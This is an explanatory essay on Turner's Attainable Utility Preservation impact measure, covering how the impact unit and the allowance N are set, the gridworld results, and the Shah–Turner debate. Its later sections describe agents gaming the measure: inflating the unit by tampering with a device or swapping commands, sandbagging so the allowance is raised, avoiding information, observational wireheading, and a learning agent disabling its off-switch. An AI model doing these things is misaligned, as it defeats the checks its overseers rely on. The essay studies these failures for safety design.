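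A horizon can also be too short for the agent's stock of resources. Turner asks what happens if an agent uses up everything except what it needs for the next *m* steps. If it has fuel for 1,000 steps and a horizon of 100, it could burn 900 steps' worth without lowering any attainable utility, because each is calculated over only the next 100 steps. Turner says the unit "possibly covers this" but doesn't explain how. The likely reason is that making the paperclip would also use only surplus resources. Its penalty would then be zero, and a zero unit triggers a separate rule.

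### When the unit reaches zero

Turner adds a rule to avoid dividing by zero. If either the immediate or the long-term penalty of the reference action is zero, the agent assigns the 1.01 penalty to every action except the null action, so it does nothing. Turner says that if the agent signals that it has entered this mode, its operators can take it offline immediately.

He applies the rule to an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an agent can turn any arrangement of matter into any other and back again, so nothing it does changes what it could do next. Every penalty is therefore zero, including the paperclip's. The penalties alone would not stop the agent from rearranging the universe, but under the rule it does nothing.

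Turner describes this result as trivial and unrepresentative, and it does depend entirely on the unit being exactly zero. An agent that is merely close to omnipotent would have a tiny unit above zero, and the rule would not apply. In the model above, imagine that the agent needs one step to recover from making a paperclip and three steps to rebuild a city it has demolished. Demolishing the city would count as three units, well within an allowance of ten. The people who live there would not agree that it was worth three paperclips. The formula measures how hard it is for the *agent* to recover its options, and as the agent's abilities outgrow ours, that becomes a worse guide to what we have lost. (Turner doesn't discuss this case.)

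He considers an agent that is far more capable but not omnipotent, with a solar system's worth of matter optimized for computing. Because the agent keeps recalculating the unit, he expects its penalties and budget to stay roughly the same. It might still make several times as many paperclips, since it would find more efficient ways to use the budget. An allowance of ten paperclips' worth of impact therefore doesn't limit the agent to ten paperclips, and a designer who wants no more than ten has to write that into the agent's goal.

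A shortage of resources moves the unit the other way, making it larger. Suppose each auxiliary goal is attainable in proportion to the agent's remaining charge, and the battery has enough left for four paperclips. Making one then lowers each attainable utility by a quarter. If those utilities are all near 1, the unit is about 0.25, and an N of 10 gives a budget of 2.5. The budget no longer limits single actions, even though N hasn't changed. Using the smallest unit calculated so far would prevent this, provided the agent calculated one while its battery was full.

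The zero-unit rule also covers an agent that is certain to be shut down before the epoch ends, whatever it does. Once it is off, all its attainable utilities are zero, so every long-term penalty is zero when calculated at the end of the plan. Without the rule, the agent would have no long-term reason for restraint. The rule makes it do nothing (Turner's Lemma 3). Turner calls the unit a "canary" for the long-term penalty, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

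The lemma requires complete certainty. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it will still be running. Its long-term penalties are then about a thousandth of their usual size, but not zero, so the lemma doesn't apply. The immediate penalties still restrain the agent, but effects that only show up later now add very little penalty.

Certainty would also cause trouble in ordinary use. Suppose the operators of a warehouse robot plan to scrap it in five years, and the epoch lasts a hundred years. If the robot is certain of this, it won't move any boxes. Both of these consequences follow from the lemma, though Turner doesn't state either of them.

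### When people accept nothing but the paperclip

Shah's main objection was that people might understand the reference action and be comfortable with it, but be slightly more likely to turn the agent off if it took any other action. The agent would then be unable to take any of those other actions.

As a rough example, suppose the unit is 0.001 and N is 10, so the budget is 0.01, and all the attainable utilities are close to 1 while the agent is running. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by just one percentage point lowers each of them by about 0.01, which uses the entire budget. If the job gains only 0.2 of utility, the agent can raise the chance by at most 0.2 of a percentage point, and that leaves nothing for the energy the job uses.

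The objection also shows that the requirements for a reference action conflict. The designer wants an act that people accept, but the more comfortable they are with it, the less its penalty reflects the suspicion that other acts arouse. Measuring only the reference action's immediate penalty increases this difference, because the unit then excludes most of that suspicion by design, while the penalties for other actions still include all of it.

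In the 2018 post, Turner presents the same sensitivity as an advantage. He speculates that, because the unit leaves out the noise that most actions add to the chance of shutdown, the agent will be much less likely to do things people might disapprove of. In effect, it would pay some attention to human values without anyone having to write them down. He also lists the noise among the flaws of his proposal and asks how much of a problem it is.

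To strengthen the effect, he suggests that the operators commit in advance not to shut the agent down until the epoch ends, the agent reports a zero unit, or they see it behave badly. He admits that such an agent might still do small, bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

The commitment matters more than it first appears, because the penalty ignores the direction of a change. Suppose that an agent that does nothing has a 5% chance of being switched off, and that a helpful act would please its operators and lower the chance to 3%. Its attainable utilities would rise by about 0.02, and it would pay for the improvement as if it were damage. With a budget of 0.01, pleasing people is out of the question. If the operators have promised not to switch off an idle agent, the chance starts at zero and can only go up, so the penalty falls on disapproval alone. (Turner doesn't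 give this reason for the commitment.)

When Shah raised his example in the comments, Turner answered that it was "maybe true" and that he went back and forth on whether it was good. He asked Shah to imagine a desirable action whose impact, apart from random noise about approval, is low enough for the agent to choose it. The more people approve of the action, the closer the average noise is to zero, and the more likely the agent is to take it. He added that this "could be too restrictive" and that he didn't know yet.

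Shah was glad that approval could steer the agent but thought it would work only in some situations. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the agent couldn't stop it, even though it knew people wanted it to. Deflecting the asteroid would change almost everyone's prospects, including the agent's own, and approval wouldn't lower the penalty for that. Shah saw this as part of a wider conflict between safety, usefulness and independence from human values.

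The asteroid is an extreme case, and it is more relevant to how large N should be than to which act to use as the unit. Shah's original example is harder to dismiss because it applies to everyday jobs. Raising N would bring those jobs back within the impact limit, but it would also allow more impact from acts that people don't object to only because they haven't noticed them.

In a later comment, Turner announced a new way of calculating the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same result however a plan was divided into actions. Splitting a plan into finer steps would then no longer raise its penalty, and he tentatively believed the noise about approval would disappear too. If he is right, Shah's example no longer stops the agent from working. The change could also remove the benefit Turner had claimed for the noise, because random variation and real disapproval both enter the calculation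 as changes in the chance of shutdown.

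## Setting the number of units allowed

After choosing a reference action, the designer must decide how many units, N, to allow. In the 2018 post, Turner recommends starting with a small N, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent is capable enough to be useful.

If the agent does nothing at N = 1, the designer tries N = 2, then N = 3. She works upwards so that she meets the less harmful mistake, an idle agent, before the more harmful one, an agent allowed too much impact.

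### Reasons for starting small

A low N keeps the total penalty low, so the size of the agent's impact shouldn't surprise anyone. Turner also worries that a capable agent searching very hard for high-scoring plans will tend to find any flaw in a safety measure. He thinks a small budget prevents quite a few of the bad results.

He also considers that an unaligned agent, one whose goal conflicts with what its designers want, might pretend to be low-impact while it has a large impact budget. If the designers start with a small budget, the same agent is allowed little impact.

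This helps only if the agent makes an honest effort with a small budget. It might instead act helpless so that its operators raise N, which would benefit a later version of itself. Turner, though, expects it to do its best with its "meager budget". Acting helpless would require the two versions to cooperate acausally, meaning that each helps the other without communicating because each can predict how the other reasons. He expects an AUP agent to refuse if the cooperation would increase impact, because the penalty counts that impact as the agent's own. The agent also has no reason to cooperate with anyone beyond the current epoch.

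That argument looks weaker if the operators raise N in the middle of an epoch. Doing nothing carries no penalty, so if a week of idleness reliably leads to a larger N, waiting could be worth more to the agent than doing a small job now. Turner's formal agent can't reason this way, because its planning rule assumes that it will choose all its later actions under the present N. A real agent might be able to. The designer could give her test agents short epochs and raise N only between them, but a short epoch also leaves less time for long-term penalties to show up. (Turner doesn't discuss this problem.)

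He does admit the more basic limitation that nobody knows which new plans N + 1 allows before trying it. This is why he wants the designer to stop at the first useful agent, even if a slightly larger N might give her a better one.

### A safe range of N

Suppose a robot's stated goal is to dry out a flooded basement by evening, and its utility is the share of the water it removes. It can run a pump, which removes 60% of the water and has an impact of 0.03. It can also knock out a load-bearing wall, which removes all the water and brings down the house, with an impact of 0.5. The stated goal doesn't mention the house. The impact unit is 0.01. (All the figures are invented.)

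The agent prefers pumping to doing nothing when 0.6 is greater than 0.03/(0.01 × N), so N must be above 5. Knocking out the wall adds 0.4 utility and 0.47 impact compared with pumping. By the rule for comparing two plans, the agent prefers knocking out the wall once the budget exceeds 0.47/0.4 = 1.175, or 117.5 units.

| N | Budget | Net value of pumping | Net value of knocking out the wall | Result |
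|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | −9 | ties with inaction |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.100 | −7.333 | pumps |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.540 | 0 | pumps |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.541 | 0.020 | pumps |
| 117 | 1.17 | 0.574 | 0.573 | pumps |
| 118 | 1.18 | 0.575 | 0.576 | knocks out the wall |

The robot does what the designer wants at every N from 6 to 117. At 118 it destroys the house, and she could not have predicted this from its behavior at 117.

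Settings in the middle of the table can also be dangerous. From N = 51 upwards, knocking out the wall is better than doing nothing, and the robot leaves the wall alone only because pumping is better still. If the pump breaks down, a robot with N = 60 will knock out the wall, while one with N = 6 would stay idle. A designer who tests only with a working pump could think 60 is well within the safe range.

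Under the constraint form of the budget, the agent takes the highest-scoring plan whose impact fits, so the robot would start pumping at N = 3 and knock out the wall at N = 50. The catastrophe therefore happens at about 17 times the smallest useful budget, compared with 23.5 times under the scaled penalty. Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) concentrates on the scaled form partly because it tends to leave a larger margin before catastrophe.

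He also proves that each plan is best over at most one unbroken range of budgets. If the robot pumps at N = 6 and at N = 60, it would therefore pump at every N in between, provided that the unit and the situation stay the same. The designer can use past tests this way to infer what the robot would do between values she has tried, but not what it would do at the next value up, N = 61.

In principle she could list every plan and calculate all the switching points in advance. TurnTrout gives a procedure for this, but its running time grows with the square of the number of plans, and he notes that the set of plans is usually huge.

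### When the unit is too coarse

Now suppose the designer chose a reference action with a penalty of 0.6. At N = 1 the budget is 0.6, pumping is worth 0.55, and knocking out the wall is worth about 0.17. Raising N to 2 makes the budget 1.2, and knocking out the wall is then worth more than pumping, 0.583 to 0.575. She has one safe setting instead of 112.

The budgets at which the robot changes its plan are the same as before, namely 0.05 and 1.175. The larger unit just gives her fewer places to stop between them. With a unit of 1.2 she would have none, because the robot would already choose the wall at N = 1. (The 2018 formula couldn't produce a unit that large, since no single action has a penalty above 1, but a designer using a different scale could.)

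TurnTrout sets a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a team has proved that catastrophic plans become attractive only at twice the budget at which reasonable ones do. The team plans to start with an allowance of 1 and raise it modestly. TurnTrout points out that nobody has shown 1 to be safe. The proof covers only the ratio between the two budgets, so 1 could already be above both. He suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising the allowance by that amount each time.

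Raising N by one at most doubles the budget, and only the step from 1 to 2 doubles it. So if the catastrophic budget is more than twice the first useful one, and N = 1 is below the catastrophic budget, raising N one unit at a time will reach a useful budget before a catastrophic one. (TurnTrout doesn't say this, but it follows from the arithmetic.) Raising N tenfold each time would be much quicker, but the catastrophic budget would then have to be more than ten times the first useful one to give the same assurance.

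### How much worse a catastrophe has to be

The basement has only two plans, and the designer knows the utility and impact of both. In practice she knows neither the full list of plans nor which of them the agent will find attractive. TurnTrout's main result gives her a guarantee from just four numbers:

- the impact of the smallest catastrophe
- the largest impact among the reasonable plans worth considering
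- the utility of the best reasonable plan
- the lowest utility that she would still accept as reasonable

Only plans "worth considering" count, because the agent will never choose a plan when another one scores higher with no more impact.

Suppose she would accept any result that removes at least 40% of the water, and the best reasonable plan removes 60%. No reasonable plan worth considering has an impact above 0.03, and no catastrophe has one below 0.5. There may be other plans she hasn't thought of. The most troublesome would score just under 0.4 with almost no impact, because the robot would keep choosing it the longest as the budget grew. Pumping would still overtake it once the budget passed 0.03/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.15, or 15 units, so some reasonable plan must win by then.

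For the catastrophe, she assumes the opposite, that it appears as early as possible. It scores a perfect 1 with an impact of only 0.5, while the reasonable plan it competes with scores only 0.4 with an impact of 0.03. Even then, the agent won't choose the catastrophe until the budget reaches (0.5 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.78, which is 78 units.

She can therefore set N anywhere from 16 to 78 on the first try. This range is narrower than the true one, 6 to 117, because it has to hold for every set of plans that fits her four numbers. Dividing one bound by the other gives the general formula for utilities between 0 and 1:

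catastrophic budget / reasonable budget ≥ (C − S)/S × (b − w)/(1 − w)

Here C is the smallest catastrophic impact, S is the largest reasonable impact, *b* is the utility of the best reasonable plan, and *w* is the lowest acceptable utility. In the example, the right-hand side is about 5.2. The size of the unit cancels because it would multiply both budgets by the same factor.

The formula also shows how large the ratio of impacts must be to guarantee a safe range. With *b* at 0.6 and *w* at 0.4, the right-hand side rises above 1 only when the smallest catastrophe has more than four times the impact of the largest reasonable plan. Slightly more impact isn't enough, because catastrophes also score higher on the stated goal and the penalty has to outweigh that advantage.

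TurnTrout calls a range α-buffered when the ratio of the catastrophic budget to the reasonable one is at least 1 + α. In his example, catastrophes have ten times the impact of reasonable plans, *b* is 0.3 above *w*, and *w* is 0.4. A simpler formula, C/S × (b − w), gives a ratio of 3, or 2-buffering. The formula above gives a ratio of 4.5, which he calls 4.5-buffering but is 3.5-buffering by his definition. The error doesn't affect the argument, and he thinks even 2-buffering is probably more than anyone needs.

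A designer can supply the two utilities fairly easily, because she decides what counts as a good enough job. The smallest catastrophic impact is much harder to supply, because she has to be confident that no disaster, including any that nobody has imagined, has an impact below, say, fifty paperclips. TurnTrout concedes that the reasoning about this ratio will still be informal, but thinks it is at least "informal reasoning about the right thing". He contrasts it with assuming that the penalty is probably severe enough.

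### What the first workable N measures

Suppose finishing a task scores 1 and anything less scores 0. The agent stays idle until the budget exceeds the impact of the lowest-impact plan that finishes the task. If that impact is 0.034 and the unit is 0.01, the agent first acts at N = 4. Raising N one step at a time therefore lets the designer measure the least impact that completes the task, in units and rounded up.

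When a plan's utility is less than 1, the smallest N at which the robot acts overstates the plan's impact. Pumping out the basement has an impact of three units, but the robot doesn't start until N = 6, because a plan with a utility of 0.6 needs a budget of more than 3/0.6 = 5 units. The designer can recover the impact by multiplying the budget at which the robot is indifferent by the plan's utility, which here gives 5 × 0.6 = 3 units.

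A task that allows partial success complicates the measurement further. Suppose the robot can also bail out 30% of the water with a bucket, with an impact of only 0.005. It starts bailing at N = 2 and switches to the pump at N = 9. The first sign of activity is then a half-finished job, and the designer has to decide whether that is useful enough to stop. (None of these examples is Turner's, but all of them follow from his formula.)

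The first workable N also depends on the agent, because it reflects the lowest-impact plan that agent can find. A clumsy robot might need twenty units of impact for a job that a skilled one does with three, so an N that suits one robot may be far too high for its replacement.

More seriously, the search finds the least impact that completes the task, even if that impact is unacceptable. Suppose the robot has no pump or bucket and can dry the basement only by knocking out the wall. If the designer raises N in small steps, the robot stays idle until the fiftieth, when it knocks out the wall and the house collapses. Before she starts, she therefore needs to decide the highest N she would accept for this job, and to give up on the job if the robot is still idle at that N. A well-chosen reference action helps because she can at least ask whether a dry basement justifies fifty paperclips' worth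 of disruption.

### The temptation to keep going

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scheme is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning", and Turner, who reports the objection, agrees. Turner doesn't explain how the abuse would happen, but the basement example shows one way.

Suppose that, besides using the pump or the wall, the robot can dig a drainage channel through the garden. The channel removes 80% of the water and has an impact of 0.15. The robot starts pumping at N = 6, and a team following Turner's advice stops there. A greedier team sees that the basement is still wet and keeps raising N. The robot's behavior doesn't change for the next 54 raises, but at N = 61 it digs the channel, which leaves the basement drier than before.

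By now the team has raised N sixty times without an accident, and persisting has brought results, so it has good reason to try for the last 20% of the water. The robot keeps digging channels up to N = 175, but at N = 176 it knocks out the wall. Until then it had only been repeating the same plan, though the long stretch without an accident felt like evidence of safety.

The channel's one good effect is to postpone the catastrophe from N = 118 to N = 176, because a robot that can already remove 80% of the water gains less by knocking out the wall. TurnTrout proves a general version of this, which he calls "deals get worse over time": once an agent has adopted a good plan, any more ambitious plan offers a poorer return on its extra impact than it did before. This gives a greedy team more room for error under the scaled penalty, but the team can't use the result to work out how much room it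 has.

Turner defends the scheme because he sees no better option. He doesn't know of a robust way to find the "lowest workable-yet-safe impact level" automatically without building in human values. The search described above finds the lowest workable level, but someone still has to judge whether it is safe. He prefers raising N to using a method with no adjustable number, because nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate under such a method. He also likes being able to use some experimentation in designing a safe AI. He leaves open whether a simple, general level of impact could be "good enough" for any task, and whether that is even the right question.

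A team could reduce this temptation by writing down what counts as a useful result before the first test. If it has agreed that a 60% dry basement is enough, it would have to openly break its own rule to continue past N = 6. The rule prevents the team from moving its target each time the robot improves, but it doesn't make the next step any safer.

### Evidence from gridworlds

Turner first tested raising N in a draft paper he announced in December 2018. He said its experiments supported the method as a safe way to find a level of impact that is "just right". He also pointed out two results that looked odd.

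In one test, a gridworld, the agent should reach its goal without stopping a human from eating sushi. At N = 90, the results showed the agent interfering with the human. Turner was fairly sure that this came from how the agent learned its attainable utilities while acting, because agents that planned with the learned values behaved well at the same budget. In the other test, a puzzle, the agent should avoid pushing a block into a corner. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, with an average score of 0.45, which seemed low to him. He later added that his suspicions had proved correct, and he updated the paper.

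The correction removes the anomaly at N = 90, but a designer who tests real agents may well find similar ones. An agent with inaccurate estimates of attainable utility also has inaccurate penalties, so it can misbehave at one N and behave well at a higher one. A single successful run is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds 14 times in 20 would pass one test 70% of the time and three in a row about a third of the time. Before raising N, the designer therefore needs enough runs to tell whether the results come from the setting or from chance.

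The February 2019 version of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* still used N, but one unit was a hundredth of the agent's total attainable utility across the auxiliary goals, rather than the impact of making a paperclip or of any other act. The default N was 150. A shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, so it counts as 100 units.

Later versions replaced N with the penalty coefficient λ. Dividing by N hundredths of the total is the same as dividing by the total and multiplying by 100/N, so λ is 100/N. The old default of N = 150 becomes a λ of about 0.67, the default that Turner and colleagues use in the later version. If the December draft used the same unit, the odd result at N = 90 corresponds to a λ of about 1.11.

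The later version has five small gridworlds, each of which tempts the agent into a particular side effect:

| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | AUP agent that plans nine steps ahead | AUP agent that only learns from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good | avoids it | avoids it |
| Damage | bumping into a pacing human | avoids it | avoids it |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch | avoids it | disables the switch |
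| Offset | rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | avoids it | avoids it |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a human | avoids it | avoids it |

An agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, though it never observed that loss. Turner and colleagues averaged the learning agent's performance over 50 trials, each with a new set of 30 random auxiliary goals. In each trial, the agent practiced for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. It moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed what it had learned.

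They also varied λ, and in the gridworld with the crate, the agent started to cause side effects when λ was small. They conclude that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent does its job, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This is Turner's 2018 procedure in the new notation, since lowering λ is the same as raising N.

When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal in any of these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals and all its attainable utilities drop to zero. The penalty then equals the total that the formula divides it by, which makes the scaled penalty exactly 1. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

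In the older notation, a designer who raised N from 1 would therefore see the agent ignore its goal up to N = 100. She would learn little about crates or vases from this threshold, because ending the episode uses the hundred units however carefully the agent behaved beforehand. A warehouse robot can keep acting after it delivers a box, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold outside the gridworlds.

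The off-switch world also shows that a safe range may not exist. The agent that only learns from experience left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, where it stops completing tasks in the other worlds, so no single λ makes it both safe and useful. The cause is its one-step comparison with inaction, which misses most of the effect of avoiding shutdown. If an agent's penalty misses an important effect, raising N in careful steps won't help, because the agent may become dangerous before it becomes useful.

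Turner and colleagues always divided by total attainable utility, so none of these experiments tests a reference action. The results are some evidence that a designer can find a good setting by starting strict and loosening gradually, but only with that total as the unit. The size of a unit based on a paperclip might change from step to step in ways that the total does not.

### Whether a safe and useful N exists

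Rohin Shah doubted that any impact measure could do everything Turner wanted. He thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while still letting the agent do useful things. His example of people who accept only the reference action showed one way the agent could fail to be useful.

He also offered a deliberately useless measure that gives every action except inaction a penalty of 1.01. It needs no information about human values, and it prevents every catastrophe an agent could cause by acting. Changing N wouldn't make it useful, since the penalty doesn't depend on N. Shah pointed out that this measure met every requirement on Turner's published list for impact measures, except that it didn't rest on a natural, intuitive concept. He wanted the list to say that the AI must be able to do things.

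Turner answered that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. AUP rules out methods that have too much impact, so it would make a goal unreachable only if every method of reaching it had too much impact. In the basement example, a small N rules out the wall but still allows the pump.

Shah's other argument was about safety. Suppose people had cared enormously that no AI should ever beat humans at the board game Go. Building AlphaGo, the program that did so, arguably had a tiny impact by any measure that ignores human values, so such a measure would have allowed what those people considered a catastrophe. Turner wondered whether this kind of criticism could be proved wrong. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact and said he had yet to see one.

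The lack of a counterexample didn't reassure Shah. By his account, he would raise a strange case, and Turner would reply that some other part of the design dealt with it. Unless that part captured the underlying idea, Shah thought another bad case probably existed. To change his mind, Turner would have to give an argument that covered all possible cases, or show that the underlying idea didn't matter.

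Turner's 2020 result about four numbers covers all possible plans, but it assumes that catastrophes have several times the impact of useful work. In *Reframing Impact*, the series of posts that includes the result, Turner wants a measure that is easy to specify, places catastrophes far away and places reasonable plans nearby. He thanks Shah for suggesting these three properties. The result shows what a designer gains if a measure has the last two, but it doesn't show that AUP has them.

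Another participant in the 2018 discussion questioned whether the condition would hold for the work people most want from advanced AI. He imagined systems that help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI. In his view, the likely disaster is a world that changes faster and faster until people can no longer steer it. He asked in what sense such a disaster has a higher objective impact than the help people wanted. If an AI that reforms an institution well has about the same impact as one that reforms it badly, no value of N will allow the first and forbid the second.

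Turner replied that limiting impact could still slow the situation down, because each agent could change the world only by a limited amount in any direction. He added that a good measure would keep the combined effect of many agents within the sum of their budgets. That sum can be large. A designer may be comfortable with ten paperclips' worth of impact from one robot, but if she sells 100,000 robots with the same setting, she has allowed a million paperclips' worth.

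## Keeping the agent from distorting the comparison

Every limit so far, whether on one robot or on 100,000, applies to the scaled penalty, which is an act's AUP penalty divided by N times the impact unit. The designer sets N, but the agent can affect the other two numbers. It can increase the impact unit by making the reference action more impactful, or it can lower the AUP penalty by making its own acts register as less impactful than they are.

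If N = 10, the unit is 0.001 and an act has a penalty of 0.05, the scaled penalty is 5, more than any plan could make up for. Making the unit ten times larger or the recorded penalty ten times smaller would reduce the scaled penalty to 0.5. The larger unit does more harm because it also makes the scaled penalty of every later act ten times smaller.

### Inflating the unit

The obvious target is the paperclip device. The agent only predicts what sending the signal would do, so it can make the device very wasteful without ever paying for the waste. Suppose a job gains 0.9 of utility and has a penalty of 0.05. The agent could first alter the device so that each paperclip would take ten times as much energy, and the alteration has a penalty of 0.002. (The figures here and in the examples below are invented.)

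| Plan | Scaled penalty, altering the device | Scaled penalty, job | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do the job | 0 | 5 | −4.1 |
| alter the device, then do the job | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Turner scales each step by the unit at that step, so the alteration counts against the old budget of 0.01 and the job counts against the new budget of 0.1.

An even easier trick follows from an exchange about a different problem. As an example of AUP overestimating impact, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a scrambler that changes which of the agent's commands produces which act. Switching the scrambler on alters nothing in the outside world, and an agent that knows the pattern can still do everything it could before. But the penalty is huge, because the command for doing nothing now does something. Turner replied that the penalty would be about zero if the scrambler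 swapped only the other commands.

If he is right, the agent could swap the paperclip signal with the command that runs a furnace for an hour. It can still do both things, so its attainable utilities stay the same. The unit, though, is the penalty for sending the signal, and the signal now starts the furnace. If an hour of the furnace has a penalty of 0.05, the unit has grown fiftyfold at almost no cost. (Neither Armstrong nor Turner draws this conclusion.)

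Using up the agent's supplies also raises the unit. Suppose the battery holds enough charge for *c* paperclips, and every auxiliary goal has an attainable utility of *c*/(*c* + 10), so that each extra bit of charge helps less than the one before. The last column below is for an act that uses no energy, such as publishing a password, and has a fixed penalty of 0.1.

| Charge left, in paperclips | Attainable utility | Impact unit | Budget at N = 10 | Scaled penalty, publishing the password |
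|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.0041 | 0.041 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0263 | 0.263 | 0.4 |

The agent would gain little by wasting charge on purpose. Burning one paperclip's worth of charge counts as one unit at any charge level, so ten burns would use the whole allowance, and going from 90 to 80 raises the unit by only 24%. Waiting would work better, because batteries lose charge while idle and doing nothing has no penalty. The agent's budget would then grow without using any of its allowance.

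### The rule against raising the unit

Turner's first safeguard in *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the 1.01 penalty to any action that the agent expects will increase the unit. This blocks both the altered device and the swapped commands, but not waiting, because inaction never carries a penalty.

The rule also blocks many actions the designer wants. An agent with enough charge for 90 paperclips has a unit of 0.00101. If it uses one paperclip's worth of charge on anything, the unit rises to 0.00103, because each remaining bit of charge now matters slightly more. Read literally, the rule forbids any such use, even making a paperclip, which is the one action everyone has agreed to accept.

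Rohin Shah raised a version of this problem in the comments. He asked how to tell which actions the agent expects to raise the unit, and Turner suggested counting any action that strictly increases the unit's expected value. Shah said he would expect that to rule out half of all actions by default, presumably because an arbitrary action is as likely to raise the unit as to lower it. He considered this a serious problem for agents with small, fine-grained sets of actions. Turner called it "a great point" but didn't suggest a fix. If the agent has a finite supply of energy, the rule would probably exclude more than half of its actions, since almost everything useful uses some of that supply.

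Allowing small increases wouldn't solve the problem. If the rule ignored any increase below 5%, the agent could raise the unit by 4% sixty times and end up with one about ten times as large. The designer might do better with a narrower rule that forbids changes to the device and to the command that triggers it, and leaves supplies out of it. She would then need some other protection against a unit that grows as the battery runs down. (Neither repair is Turner's.)

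### Keeping the smallest unit

Turner's second safeguard provides that protection. The agent still calculates the unit at every step, but it divides by the smallest nonzero value it has ever calculated, so the unit in use can never rise, whatever happens to the device, the commands or the battery. With this running minimum, a designer could probably drop the rule against raising the unit, which would let the agent use its battery charge again.

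The weakness is that a single low estimate lasts forever. Suppose a robot misreads a message one day and becomes 99% sure that its operators are about to switch it off, whatever it does. All its attainable utilities fall to a hundredth of their usual size, and so does its estimate of the unit. The next day it realizes its mistake, but the low estimate remains.

| Day | New estimate | Smallest so far | Budget at N = 10 |
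|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The running minimum works as intended on the second day. On the fourth day, making one paperclip has a penalty of 0.001 again, but the unit is still 0.00001. One paperclip therefore counts as 100 units, and the robot can do almost nothing. Turner says the minimum keeps the unit in line with current circumstances and guards against "weird beliefs about shutdown", but in this example such a belief leaves the unit too small.

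The designer can get the robot working again by raising N from 10 to 1,000, which restores the budget of 0.01. But if a technician later reinstalls the software and erases the record of past estimates, the unit returns to 0.001 while N stays at 1,000. The budget is then 1, which no single action can exceed. Anyone who uses a running minimum therefore needs to store it with N and reset the two together.

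Keeping the minimum also loses some of the benefit of recalculating the unit. Turner expected the unit to rise and fall with the impacts it scales, but the minimum can only fall. When the battery has only enough charge for ten paperclips, making one has a penalty of 0.026. If the unit is still 0.00101 from when the battery was nearly full, that one paperclip counts as 26 units. The agent stops working until someone recharges the battery, which is inconvenient but safe.

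If she let old estimates expire after, say, a month, an agent with a flat battery could get a larger budget just by waiting a month.

### Reasons to protect a large unit

An agent under a running minimum can't make the unit larger, but it can still benefit by stopping it from shrinking. Suppose the operators first switch on the robot with only enough charge for ten paperclips. Its unit is 0.0263 and its budget is 0.263. Once it has recharged to 90, its budget will permanently be 0.0101. The robot therefore does better by finishing its most disruptive work before recharging. The rule against raising the unit doesn't prevent this, because delaying a recharge doesn't raise the unit.

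If the operators try to recharge the robot, however, the ordinary penalty is enough to keep it from stopping them. With a full battery, its attainable utilities would be 0.9, so keeping them at 0.5 would incur a penalty of 0.4, which is over its budget. The designer can avoid the problem by charging the battery fully before the robot calculates its first unit.

Stopping the agent from avoiding information is harder. Suppose the unit is 0.001, N is 10, and a job gains 0.7 but has a penalty of 0.004 that doesn't depend on the battery. The scaled penalty is 0.4, so the job is worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The robot could first check a gauge that is equally likely to show that the unit should be 0.0005 or 0.0015. At 0.0005, the scaled penalty doubles to 0.8, and the robot gives up the job. At 0.0015, the running minimum stays at 0.001, so the job is still worth 0.3. Checking the gauge therefore lowers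 the robot's expected value from 0.3 to 0.15, so the robot does better if it doesn't check.

Without the running minimum, the expected value after checking would be about 0.22. Any unit that changes with new information can create this incentive, and the running minimum makes it stronger.

This matters for Turner's claim that AUP is dynamically consistent. He lists dynamic consistency as a requirement for an impact measure, meaning that the agent should expect to judge outcomes later as it judges them now and should have no incentive to get around the measure. His theorem on dynamic consistency assumes a constant unit. He argues informally that the agent's evaluations still agree over time if it recalculates the unit and replaces it with the running minimum, because the agent scales future steps by the unit it will have then and never expects its model to change in any particular direction.

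He is right that a rational agent doesn't expect its estimate to drift. In the example, the average of 0.0005 and 0.0015 is 0.001, the same as before. But the smallest estimate so far can only stay the same or fall, and the robot expects it to be 0.00075 after checking the gauge. The argument also addresses only the first part of the definition. An agent that correctly predicts how it will scale its later acts can still prefer a future in which the scale is more generous. Its consistency just means that it will plan around the unit and keep to the plan. (None of this is in the post or the comments.)

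One commenter asked whether the agent could get around the measure more directly by rewriting its own code to delete the penalty and keep only its original goal. Turner's formula gives the agent no obvious reason to do this, because the agent judges every plan with a utility function that includes the penalty. It would judge the plan to delete the penalty the same way, and that plan leads to a future full of high-impact acts. Turner does list a related flaw in the proposal, which is that the agent might change its decision rule to one that searches less hard for the best plan. He says he doesn't know how to reason about that.

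### Acts that register as smaller than they are

Turner lists several ways for an agent to reduce its calculated penalty while doing what it would have done anyway. He adds that there are probably more.

The most direct way for the agent to distort the comparison is observational wireheading. An agent wireheads when it gets a good score by controlling its own inputs instead of doing its task. Here, the agent would build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that score well for that goal. Every auxiliary goal would look as attainable as before, so the agent could pursue its main goal without restraint.

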